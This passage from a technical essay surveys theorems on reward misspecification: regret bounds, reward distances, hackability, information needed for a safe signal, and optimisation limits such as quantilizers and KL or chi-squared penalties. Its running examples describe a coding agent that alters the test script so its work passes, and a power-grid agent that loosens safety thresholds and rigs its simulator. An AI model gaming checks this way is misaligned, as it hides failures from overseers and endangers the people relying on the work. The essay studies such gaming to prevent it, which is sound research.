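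The bound is much weaker for tasks with a single reward at the end. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps and is worth 1 on completion, or 0.82 after discounting with a factor of 0.99. The signal values the repair correctly but also gives 0.01 for each step the agent spends tidying the code, which is worth nothing. Tidying forever earns a total signal of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so an agent that maximises the signal never makes the repair. It loses the full 0.82, although the signal is wrong by at most 0.01 per step.

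*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of the bound that replaces ε with K times the signal's average error on a data distribution. K is a number large enough that, at any time, the best policy for each reward makes every transition at most K times as often as it appears in the data. A transition is a move from one state of the environment to another by a particular action.

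### Distances between reward functions

Some signals have large errors but cause no regret. One example is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from state s to state s′. The potential Φ assigns a number to every state. Developers use shaping to give an agent feedback before it finishes a task.

For example, let Φ be the number of passing tests, with γ = 0.99. An agent that breaks one of five passing tests receives an extra reward of 0.99 × 4 − 5 = −1.04, and when it repairs the test it receives 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 0.95. After discounting the second amount, the total is −0.0995. Leaving all five tests passing for two steps gives the same total. If the developers instead gave a bonus each time a test started to pass, the agent could keep collecting it by breaking and repairing the same test.

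Shaping is harmless because each potential that one step adds is subtracted at the next. Over an endless run with a bounded potential, only −Φ(first state) remains, which is the same for every policy. If the potentials are in the thousands, the signal can be wrong by thousands at each step without changing how it ranks policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the best policy. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward can lead to a worse policy, apart from multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

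Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping and scale. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), where a is the action, with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is the average over a random action A and random states S and S′. This average cancels any shaping in the first term. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

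The distance is useful because it applies to environments other than the one used in training. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on that reward goes to A, so its behaviour looks correct when tested. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

Their theorem limits regret to 16K‖R*‖/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, where ‖R*‖ measures the overall size of the true reward and K is the coverage factor defined above. We can apply it to the coding agent by treating the five outcomes as actions in a one-step task, with the reference policy's outputs as the data. The EPIC distance is only 0.22, but K is 100 because the policy that maximises the signal always alters the script, an outcome that appears in only 1% of the data. The resulting bound on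 regret is more than 25,000 points, although the largest possible loss on the task is 100.

In Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), *STARC*, the authors measure regret against a more informative scale, namely the difference in true value between the best and worst policies. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison and covers a family of distances. Each one removes shaping, averages the reward over the possible next states after an action, rescales the result to a standard size and measures how far apart the two rewards are. If the signal prefers one policy to another, the loss from following that preference is at most

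U × (best true value − worst true value) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant. Whenever the distance is large, there are therefore two policies that the signal ranks in the wrong order at a substantial cost. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. EPIC has neither guarantee on this scale, because a reward can be large in size even if every policy earns nearly the same total.

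A STARC distance that weights the coding agent's five outcomes equally is 1.18, where 0 means the same ranking and 2 means opposite rewards. The altered script counts as much as any other outcome in this distance, but it has little effect on the correlation of 0.91 because it is rare in the reference policy's outputs, on which the correlation is measured.

Skalse and colleagues compared distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC distance with the same choice of norm. They then estimated distances from samples in a simulated robot-arm task. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose exact distance is 0, and 1.71 for the opposite reward, whose exact distance is 2. The estimates ranked the rewards sensibly but were too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

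### Predictions with a proven fallback

Algorithm designers have also found guarantees that hold even when a prediction may be completely wrong. In the standard example, ski rental, a skier can rent skis for 1 per day or buy them for b, but she doesn't know how many days, x, the trip will last. If she knew x, she would pay the smaller of x and b. Without a prediction, she can rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b, which never costs more than twice that amount.

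Suppose a learned model predicts that the trip will last y days. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) first considers trusting the prediction completely. The skier buys on the first day if y is at least b and otherwise rents throughout. This is optimal when the prediction is right. But if the model predicts fewer than b days and the trip lasts much longer, the skier keeps renting, and her cost can be arbitrarily many times the optimum.

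Their better algorithm uses a number λ between 0 and 1 to set how far to trust the model. If the model predicts a long trip (y ≥ b), the skier buys at the start of day λb, and otherwise at the start of day b/λ, with both rounded up. Two guarantees follow:

- **Consistency:** if the prediction is right, the cost is at most 1 + λ times the optimum. On a long trip, the skier rents for less than λb days and then pays b, when the optimum is b.
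- **Robustness:** however wrong the prediction is, the cost is at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum. One worst case is a trip that ends on day λb, just after the skier has bought, and the other is a trip that reaches day b/λ after the model predicted a short one.

The table gives the highest possible ratios of cost to optimum when skis cost 100.

| λ | Day of purchase, long trip predicted | Day of purchase, short trip predicted | Highest ratio, prediction right | Highest ratio, prediction wrong |
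|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores the prediction) | 100 | 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.49 | 2.99 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 1.19 | 5.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.09 | 10.99 |

Choosing the day at random improves both guarantees. With λ = 0.5 and skis priced at b = 100, the average cost is at most 1.27 times the optimum if the prediction is right and 2.61 times if it is wrong. Some trade-off is unavoidable, at least when the model predicts a probability for each trip length. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves that any algorithm whose extra cost is at most of order √b under a correct prediction can incur an extra cost of order b log b under a wrong one.

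The skier's guarantee depends on costs she can measure. She knows the price of skis and how much she has spent on rent, so she can switch at the right moment even if the model is still predicting a short trip. Using a reward model as the prediction and a safe policy as the fallback would require a similar running total of the loss on R*, which developers don't have. When the coding agent alters the test script, its score rises to 100 while the true value falls unmeasured, so nothing triggers the fallback. The method could work for the parts of an objective that developers can measure directly, such as computing time or money spent.

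### Whether anyone can verify the premises

| Result | Premise | Can developers verify it for a learned reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| Regret at most 2ε, or 2ε/(1 − γ) over many steps | Error at most ε on every output or step | Not by sampling, without knowing more about R* |
| Ratio of α(1 − δ)/(1 + δ) | Relative error at most δ everywhere, a meaningful zero, and ratio α on the signal | Not the error, though they may be able to prove α |
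| Three conditions | Limited error at the trained policy and the comparison policy | Yes, if they can measure R* on samples from both |
| EPIC | Small distance and good coverage of both optimal policies | Only against a known true reward or a trusted substitute |
| STARC | Small distance, with finitely many states and actions | Only against a known true reward or a trusted substitute |
| Predictions with a fallback | Measurable costs and a fallback with a proven ratio | The costs are not measurable if they include all of R* |

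Developers can check the third condition only after training, by measuring R* on outputs of the finished policy, even though these three conditions look the easiest to verify. If developers can also measure R* for the comparison policy, they can compare the two policies directly and do not need the bound. They cannot do this for the best possible policy, because they have no samples from it.

EPIC partly gets around the missing true reward because its distances obey the triangle inequality. If a carefully built signal is within 0.05 of R*, and a signal that is easier to produce is within 0.1 of the first, then the second is within 0.15 of R*. Someone must still establish the 0.05 bound, but Gleave and colleagues suggest that in benchmarks, one careful approximation of the true reward could serve many later comparisons.

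*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves how much data it takes to guarantee a small uniform error, meaning a small error on every input. The function to be learned is itself a neural network of a common type, and the learner can query any input and receive the exact value. Guaranteeing an error below 1/1024 for every network with 15 input variables, 7 layers and weights of at most 2 would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables, whereas a small average error requires only polynomially many. In one experiment, a network trained on 1,000 samples of a simple curve had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19, nearly 70 times as large.

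The theorem concerns the hardest function in a large class, and human preferences could be easier to learn. Berner and colleagues point out that some classes allow uniform guarantees. For example, m samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable whose degree is below m. To rely on such an exception, developers would have to know the form of R* in advance, but they usually train a reward model because they cannot write R* down.

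## The case that no fixed signal survives strong optimisation

Developers can rarely show that a signal is accurate on every output an optimiser might reach. Some researchers argue that any signal fixed in advance will stop serving its purpose once optimisation is strong enough. The theorems behind this view differ greatly in how much harm they establish. The weakest shows only that the signal and R* must differ on whether some change of policy is an improvement, while the strongest shows that, under certain assumptions, a safe signal would need more information than people could supply.

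### Policies that the signal ranks wrongly

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the average value of one and lowers that of the other. Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons, either because one function is trivial, giving every available policy the same value, or because the two are equivalent, putting all policies in the same order.

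Whether other pairs can be unhackable depends on which policies are available. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally, but the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, not the kitchen. If each policy is a fixed list of rooms, this pair is unhackable. A list with a higher score has at least one more of the two counted rooms, and the other list can make up for at most one room by including the kitchen, so the higher-scoring list is never worth less to the owner. If the robot can also choose at random, the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time scores 0.5 and is worth 1.5, so the reward ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

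Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens to every pair that is neither trivial nor equivalent once all probabilistic policies are available. The proof is short if the agent may choose between two policies by a weighted coin flip at the start and then stick to its choice:

1. Suppose a non-trivial pair is unhackable. Then some policy is best on both reward functions, and some policy is worst on both.
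2. Mixtures of the best and worst policies cover every value in between. For any third policy, one mixture matches its value on the first reward function, and one matches its value on the second.
3. If these two mixtures differ, a mixture between them is better than the third policy on one reward function and worse on the other, so the pair is hackable after all.
4. If they are the same for every policy, the two functions rank all policies identically, so the pair is equivalent.

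In the coding agent example, suppose the agent cannot alter the test script. The signal then ranks the four remaining outcomes correctly. Always delivering the repair that misses a rare input is worth 80 and scores 85. A mixture of 80% complete repairs (worth 100, scored at 95) and 20% useless changes (worth 20, scored at 20) is worth 84 but scores only 80. Switching from the mixture to the flawed repair therefore raises the signal by 5 points and lowers the true value by 4.

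Many agents choose afresh at every step and can't flip a coin once and stick to the result. In a hallway, an agent that flips once walks to one end, while one that flips at every step wanders back and forth. For these agents, the theorem relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two such sums rank all policies identically or one is constant, a small shift in the frequencies can raise one and lower the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction can make that shift. Restricting the agent to policies that already score well on the signal does not prevent this.

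A finite set of policies may not allow such small shifts. Skalse and colleagues show that every finite set has at least one unhackable pair of reward functions that is neither trivial nor equivalent. This offers developers little protection, because training changes a language model's output probabilities gradually rather than choosing from a short list of policies.

The theorem shows that a disagreement exists but gives no lower limit on its size. Without the altered script, a coding agent that maximised the signal would always deliver the complete repair, so its regret would be zero even though the pair is hackable. A signal that is wrong by at most ε everywhere can also be hackable, but the regret from maximising it cannot exceed 2ε. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and call for work on when hackable signals are approximately safe. They still suggest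 treating learned reward functions as aids to training rather than specifications to optimise.

### Attributes that the signal leaves out

A disagreement between the training signal and the intended objective leads to a large loss only under some assumptions about the objective and the environment. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) assumes that people care about L attributes of the world but reward the system for only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system keeps changing the world to raise its score.

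Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only revenue and engagement. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total value of 16. If the system shifts attention evenly towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20 when all four amounts are 5. After that, the rewarded score keeps rising until revenue and engagement each reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero, but the total falls to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

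Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the system's score is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the system could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise its score. How much is lost therefore depends on how low the omitted attributes can go.

Optimisation eventually takes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set.) The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least a fixed amount of resources, and the benefit per unit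 of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Suppose a system can trade one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue, and an amount x of either is worth 1 − e^(−x). Both start at zero. After a trade of five units, revenue contributes 0.99 and diversity contributes −147. Revenue can never contribute more than 1, while the value lost from diversity can grow without limit. If the amount of diversity could not fall below −1, trading would stop after one unit, with a total loss of about 1.1. If every unit of both were always worth the same amount, trading would not change the total value.

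These conditions do not hold for every task. The coding agent's outcomes, for example, are worth between 0 and 100, so the loss is limited, but strong optimisation may still leave the maintainers worse off than at the start.

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the system optimises the others, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this remedy to be difficult to apply when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

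Another approach is to update the objective regularly. At each update, a person rewards the attributes that currently offer the most benefit per unit of resources. On the platform, these are revenue and engagement at first. Both are at 1, where an extra unit uses much less attention than an extra unit of diversity, which is at 7. When all four attributes reach 5, they offer equal benefit per unit of attention, and the person stops the system.

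Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates lead to steady improvement if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and leaves the person able to make the updates. If the system could waste resources, the plan with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. If the two remedies are combined so that the system may trade only the most beneficial attribute against the least beneficial one, it converges to the best feasible state. All of these guarantees need someone who can tell which attributes currently matter most, which amounts to repeated partial measurements of R*.

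### How much information a safe signal needs

Developers who notice a failure can usually change the signal to rule it out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept this but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes increase its reward but also the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

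In Marklund and colleagues' model, a reward function is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. An outcome is a whole course of future observations, such as user requests, data and test logs. The designer provides R̂ before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest average R̂. The researchers treat both R* and the environment as uncertain and average over the possibilities.

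They compare two ways of acting without any information about R*. The contemporary value is the best average value of a policy chosen with no information about R* or the environment. For example, an untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best average value from maximising a reward function unrelated to R*, and they expect it to be much lower. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two values.

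Their main theorem gives the least information that R̂ must carry about R* for average performance to reach the threshold V:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/u) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − u))].

The uninformed level u is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the arbitrary optimiser obtains. The number p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring it about, averaged over possible environments.

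The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. It also assumes that knowing what an agent can bring about reveals nothing about R*.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a simple case. Each outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and one outcome in a million is attainable. We can model this by sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups and picking one at random as the group the agent can reach. The designer doesn't know which group will be picked, so R̂ has to rank a safe outcome highest in many different groups.

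With no information about R*, the top outcome in a group is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% requires at least 2.3 bits about that group. Because the rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the requirements add up to 2.3 million bits. Specifying some groups well and neglecting others cannot lower this total, because each further percentage point of success in a group requires more bits than the last.

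The same values, V = 0.5 and u = 0.01, give the following minimum amounts of information in the general theorem:

| Highest attainability, p | Information needed | Equivalent storage |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,300 bits | 0.3 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 0.3 megabytes |
| One in 10^12 | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

A rater's choice between two given responses conveys at most one bit, so the second row requires at least 2.3 million comparisons and the third at least 2.3 trillion. A large company could collect 2.3 million comparisons but not 2.3 trillion. Whether the theorem rules out a safe signal therefore depends on what is attainable, which nobody has measured.

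Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement for a coding agent to be far higher. They suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the designer would need millions or billions of safe outcomes, since most would be unattainable. The terabytes would have to come from the bracket in the formula, which grows very slowly as u falls. Reducing u from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bracket only from 2.3 to 9 bits. For the bracket to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, u would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. It could conceivably be that small if nearly all terabyte-long records are meaningless noise, but that is an extra assumption about the world.

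### Whether preferences generalise

It is unrealistic to assume that rewards are independent, because people who dislike one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, called cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and rewards are independent between cells. The only change to the formula is that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell, meaning the chance that a capable agent can bring about some outcome in it.

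Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not reduce the requirement much. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, then a cell is no more attainable than a single outcome. But the requirement can fall sharply if outcomes are attainable independently of one another. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%. If no cell is more attainable than that, the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. Real environments probably lie between these extremes. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

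Preferences may also generalise between cells. A rule against disabling safety equipment applies to power stations, aircraft and hospitals, although the outcomes have little else in common. More generally, if a program of a few megabytes could compute R*, a message of that size could convey it exactly, however many outcomes there were. The independence assumption excludes this possibility. The strength of the argument therefore depends on both attainability and how fully a short description can capture human preferences.

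The theorem also covers only agents that fully maximise a fixed consequentialist signal. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model whose parameters no longer change. Such a model might behave as though it were maximising an objective, but the theorem does not show that it does. They also see promise in letting the agent keep learning what people want after deployment, by receiving feedback or asking about outcomes it is unsure of. The signal would then no longer be fixed, as with the updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose.

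### Goldilocks' Law

Even a signal with very little information can be useful if optimisation is weak. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, in which the agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and incurs a KL penalty for departing from it. For any positive number of bits, however small, some signal carrying at most that much information achieves more than the contemporary value at some degree of optimisation. The result requires only that some starting policies may be better than others in the actual environment.

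The proof uses a signal equal to a small multiple of R* plus random noise. When optimisation begins, the average true value rises at a rate equal to that multiple times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a little optimisation must help.

The theorem shows that a suitable signal exists, but not that a particular reward model is suitable. The gain may be tiny, and the proof doesn't establish when developers should stop optimising. They would need formal limits on optimisation that apply to the signal they have.

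### When a loss is a catastrophe

Regret does not distinguish a disappointing result from a disastrous one. Suppose the best available policy is worth 1,000 points and the trained agent achieves 300, so its regret is 700. The agent has done a lot of good if the world without it would have been worth 100 points, but serious harm if that world would have been worth 700. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore measures performance against two other levels.

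The baseline value is the average value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. An outcome below it is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, since even a robot knocking over a vase would count. The orthogonal value provides a scale for the harm. It is the average value of a course of events that is statistically independent of R* and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one the shortest computer program can describe.

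Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a player of the building game Minecraft who has spent a long time constructing a city. A very short program can destroy the city by filling the world with random blocks or with only air, which the player would regard as a catastrophe. This is still much better than the worst case, which for a player with a phobia of spiders might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. They don't use the worst case as a reference level because it represents a malicious agent, whereas the usual concern is an agent that destroys things people value while pursuing something else.

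Performance is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if it is at most

η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

In a small grid world Marklund and colleagues analyse, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 or less has destroyed at least half the difference between these values, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic (η = 0.5). Adding a constant to every reward shifts all these values equally and leaves η unchanged. The baseline could therefore serve as the zero point that a multiplicative guarantee needs.

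A bound on regret rules out harm only if it is no larger than the difference in value between the best policy and the baseline. For the coding agent, doing nothing useful is worth 20 points and the complete repair is worth 100. If the agent cannot alter the test script, its regret is at most 10, so its work is worth at least 90 and the maintainers benefit. If it can alter the script, the bound is 105, which does not rule out altering it, even though that is worth less than doing nothing useful.

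In the second paper, Marklund and colleagues also give reasons to doubt parts of the information bound. They note that the present world already reflects human preferences, because people have shaped it and evolved to live in it. The outcomes an agent can reach may therefore carry information about R*, contrary to the theorem's assumption. The researchers also reject a reference level they used in an early version of the first paper, the value achieved by a highly capable agent whose goal is unrelated to human preferences. Using that level requires knowing what such an agent would do to the world, which is not obvious. The primordial value is a level of this kind, so a figure such as 0.01 for the uninformed level is a prediction about what a very capable agent would do.

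## The case for limiting how hard the signal is optimised

Much of the damage from optimisation comes from making rare outputs common, as when the coding agent goes from altering the test script 1% of the time to every time. Some researchers therefore accept the signal's errors and limit how much optimisation can raise the probability of the outputs where those errors occur. Their theorems combine the signal's error on ordinary outputs, which developers can estimate from samples, with a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. Most guarantee an improvement over the reference policy, which is weaker than bounding regret against the best policy.

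### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such limit, called a quantilizer. Her abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would choose the plan with the highest expected profit. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by signal value and samples one from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy.

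Each output in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all the others get probability zero. For any cost that is never negative, this gives

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the reference policy.

The two sides would be equal if the right-hand side counted only the top fraction. Adding the costs of the other outputs can't make that side smaller.

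With q = 0.01, the average damage rises at most a hundredfold. If ordinary traders cause an average of $10 of unmeasured damage per trade, a quantilizer that chooses among their trades causes an average of at most $1,000. Developers don't need to know what the damage consists of, only that a hundred times the reference policy's average is tolerable. If ordinary trading carries a small chance of an enormous loss, the average may be too high for a hundredfold increase to be tolerable.

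No policy with the same guarantee reaches a higher signal value than the quantilizer. If a policy made some output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, a harm that came only from that output would exceed the limit. Among policies within the limit, the quantilizer puts the most probability on the highest-scoring outputs.

For the coding agent, q = 0.01 is a bad choice because outputs that alter the script make up exactly the top 1%, so the quantilizer alters it every time. With q = 0.31, the top fraction also includes all the complete repairs. The agent then alters the script only 3% of the time, and its average true value is 96.8, compared with 92.0 for best-of-n at its peak. However, nobody could know that 0.31 was the right choice without seeing the true values.

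The limit must also apply to whole sequences of actions. An agent that samples from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence about a million (2^20) times as likely.

### Errors with thin tails

A policy with a low KL divergence can still make a few rare outputs far more likely, because KL divergence averages logarithms. A bound based on KL therefore needs an assumption about how large rare errors can be.

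Let e be the signal's error, R̂ − R*, minus its average on the reference policy's outputs. The errors have thin tails if there is a number σ such that, for every number t,

average of exp(te) under the reference policy ≤ exp(t²σ²/2).

Errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ meet this condition exactly. For any new policy,

t × (average of e) ≤ KL + log(average of exp(te) under the reference policy) ≤ KL + t²σ²/2.

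The first step holds because the new policy's KL divergence from any other policy, including one proportional to the reference policy times exp(te), can't be negative. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2·KL)/σ gives the tightest bound:

average of e ≤ σ√(2·KL).

The true value therefore rises by at least the gain in the signal minus σ√(2·KL).

The KL divergence of best-of-n is easy to calculate if no two outputs have the same signal value. Let v be the share of reference outputs that score lower than the chosen one. For a single draw, every v between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n draws, v has density n·v^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. For a finite set of outputs, Beirami and colleagues proved that this figure is an upper bound.

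| n | Highest possible KL | Highest possible rise in average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.7σ |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.7σ |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.4σ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 5.1σ |

The bound is nearly tight for a signal made up of bell-curve noise, because the largest of 1,000 independent draws is 3.24σ on average. Under this assumption, a proof supports the KL penalty that developers already use.

The coding agent's errors have a standard deviation of 10.8 points. If they had thin tails with σ = 10.8, always altering the script could raise the average error by at most 33 points. The actual increase is 97.5 points, so σ would have to be at least 32 for the bound to hold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, no σ is large enough for it to hold.

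### From correlation to improvement

Chi-squared divergence, written χ², averages the probability ratio itself:

χ² = average of (new probability / old probability) under the new policy − 1.

χ² divergence penalises concentrating on rare outputs much more heavily than KL divergence does. A policy that always alters the test script has a KL divergence of 4.6 but a χ² divergence of 99. A quantilizer's χ² divergence is 1/q − 1, so sampling from the top half (q = 0.5) gives a χ² divergence of 1.

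Laidlaw and colleagues use this divergence to prove a bound that needs no assumption about tails. They rescale the signal and the true reward so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's outputs. If Ŝ is the rescaled signal, S* the rescaled true reward and r their correlation, then

Ŝ = r·S* + W.

The remainder W is the part of the signal that doesn't follow the true reward. On the reference policy's outputs, it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². Its average under a new policy π is the sum, over all outputs, of

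[(π − π_ref)/√π_ref] × [√π_ref · W].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such a sum to the square root of the first factor's total square times the second factor's total square. These totals are χ² and 1 − r², so the average of W is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in signal − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where both gains are in standard deviations.

Suppose the signal's values follow a bell curve and the new policy samples from the top half. The policy's χ² is then 1, and the signal rises by 0.8 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, the term to subtract is 0.6, so the true value rises by at least 0.25 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the term is 0.87, and the true value could fall by as much as 0.13. At this χ², the bound guarantees an improvement for both correlations if the signal rises by more than 0.87 standard deviations, and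 for neither if it rises by less than 0.6.

With the coding agent's correlation of 0.91, the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 5.6 points for the quantilizer with q = 0.31, and the actual improvement is 23 points. For a policy that always alters the script, the bound allows a loss of up to 89 points, and the actual loss is 74.

Developers who know r can calculate this bound without the true reward, so they can train a policy to maximise it. The reference policy scores zero on the bound, so a policy that maximises it is never worse than the reference policy, but it may be no better. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy would raise both the signal and the true reward, but no policy raises the bound above zero.

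The guaranteed gain implies a limit on regret only if the reference policy is already close to the best policy. If the reference policy is within ε standard deviations of the best, the new policy's regret is at most ε minus the guaranteed gain.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the signal. It is easiest to understand by splitting the true reward instead of the signal, as S* = r·Ŝ + W′. The remainder W′ is uncorrelated with the signal, so the part of the policy's change that raised the signal doesn't affect it. If g is the gain in the signal, only χ² − g² of the divergence can do harm:

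gain in true value ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

This is the exact worst case, so nobody can prove a tighter bound from the correlation alone. The table compares the two bounds at a χ² of 1, where the signal can rise by at most one standard deviation.

| Correlation | Gain in signal | Guaranteed gain, first bound | Guaranteed gain, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
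| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Both bounds become positive at the same signal gain, √((1 − r²)χ²). The tighter bound can guarantee a larger improvement, but it doesn't guarantee improvement in any additional cases.

### Agents that act over many steps

Developers usually apply the KL penalty to the agent's choice of action at each step. This is enough for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but in a longer task, small changes at each step can lead the agent into entirely new situations. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. The trained controller gives only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range.

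They therefore measure divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Their theorem holds for this divergence, and they prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can give a similar guarantee. They train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the divergence from its output, because occupancy measures are hard to calculate directly.

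They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
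| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Small grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than the reference policy. Policies trained with the χ² penalty on occupancy did better than the reference policy in all five environments, and in glucose control the result came close to the −43.4 that Laidlaw and colleagues achieved by training on the true reward.

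However, these results are for the penalty strength that gave each method its highest true reward, and developers could not measure true reward in practice. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a chatbot directly on this model because they found that strong optimisation could exploit it too.

Liu, Sun and Zheng report that their method had better worst-case rewards than the χ² penalty in all the environments they tried. Their method was designed to maximise the worst case, so this comparison favours it, but they also found higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations. In one version, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the worst-case reward is a short list of weights. Developers can use these weights to see which flaws in the signal would do the most harm.

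### Best-of-n and a pessimistic alternative

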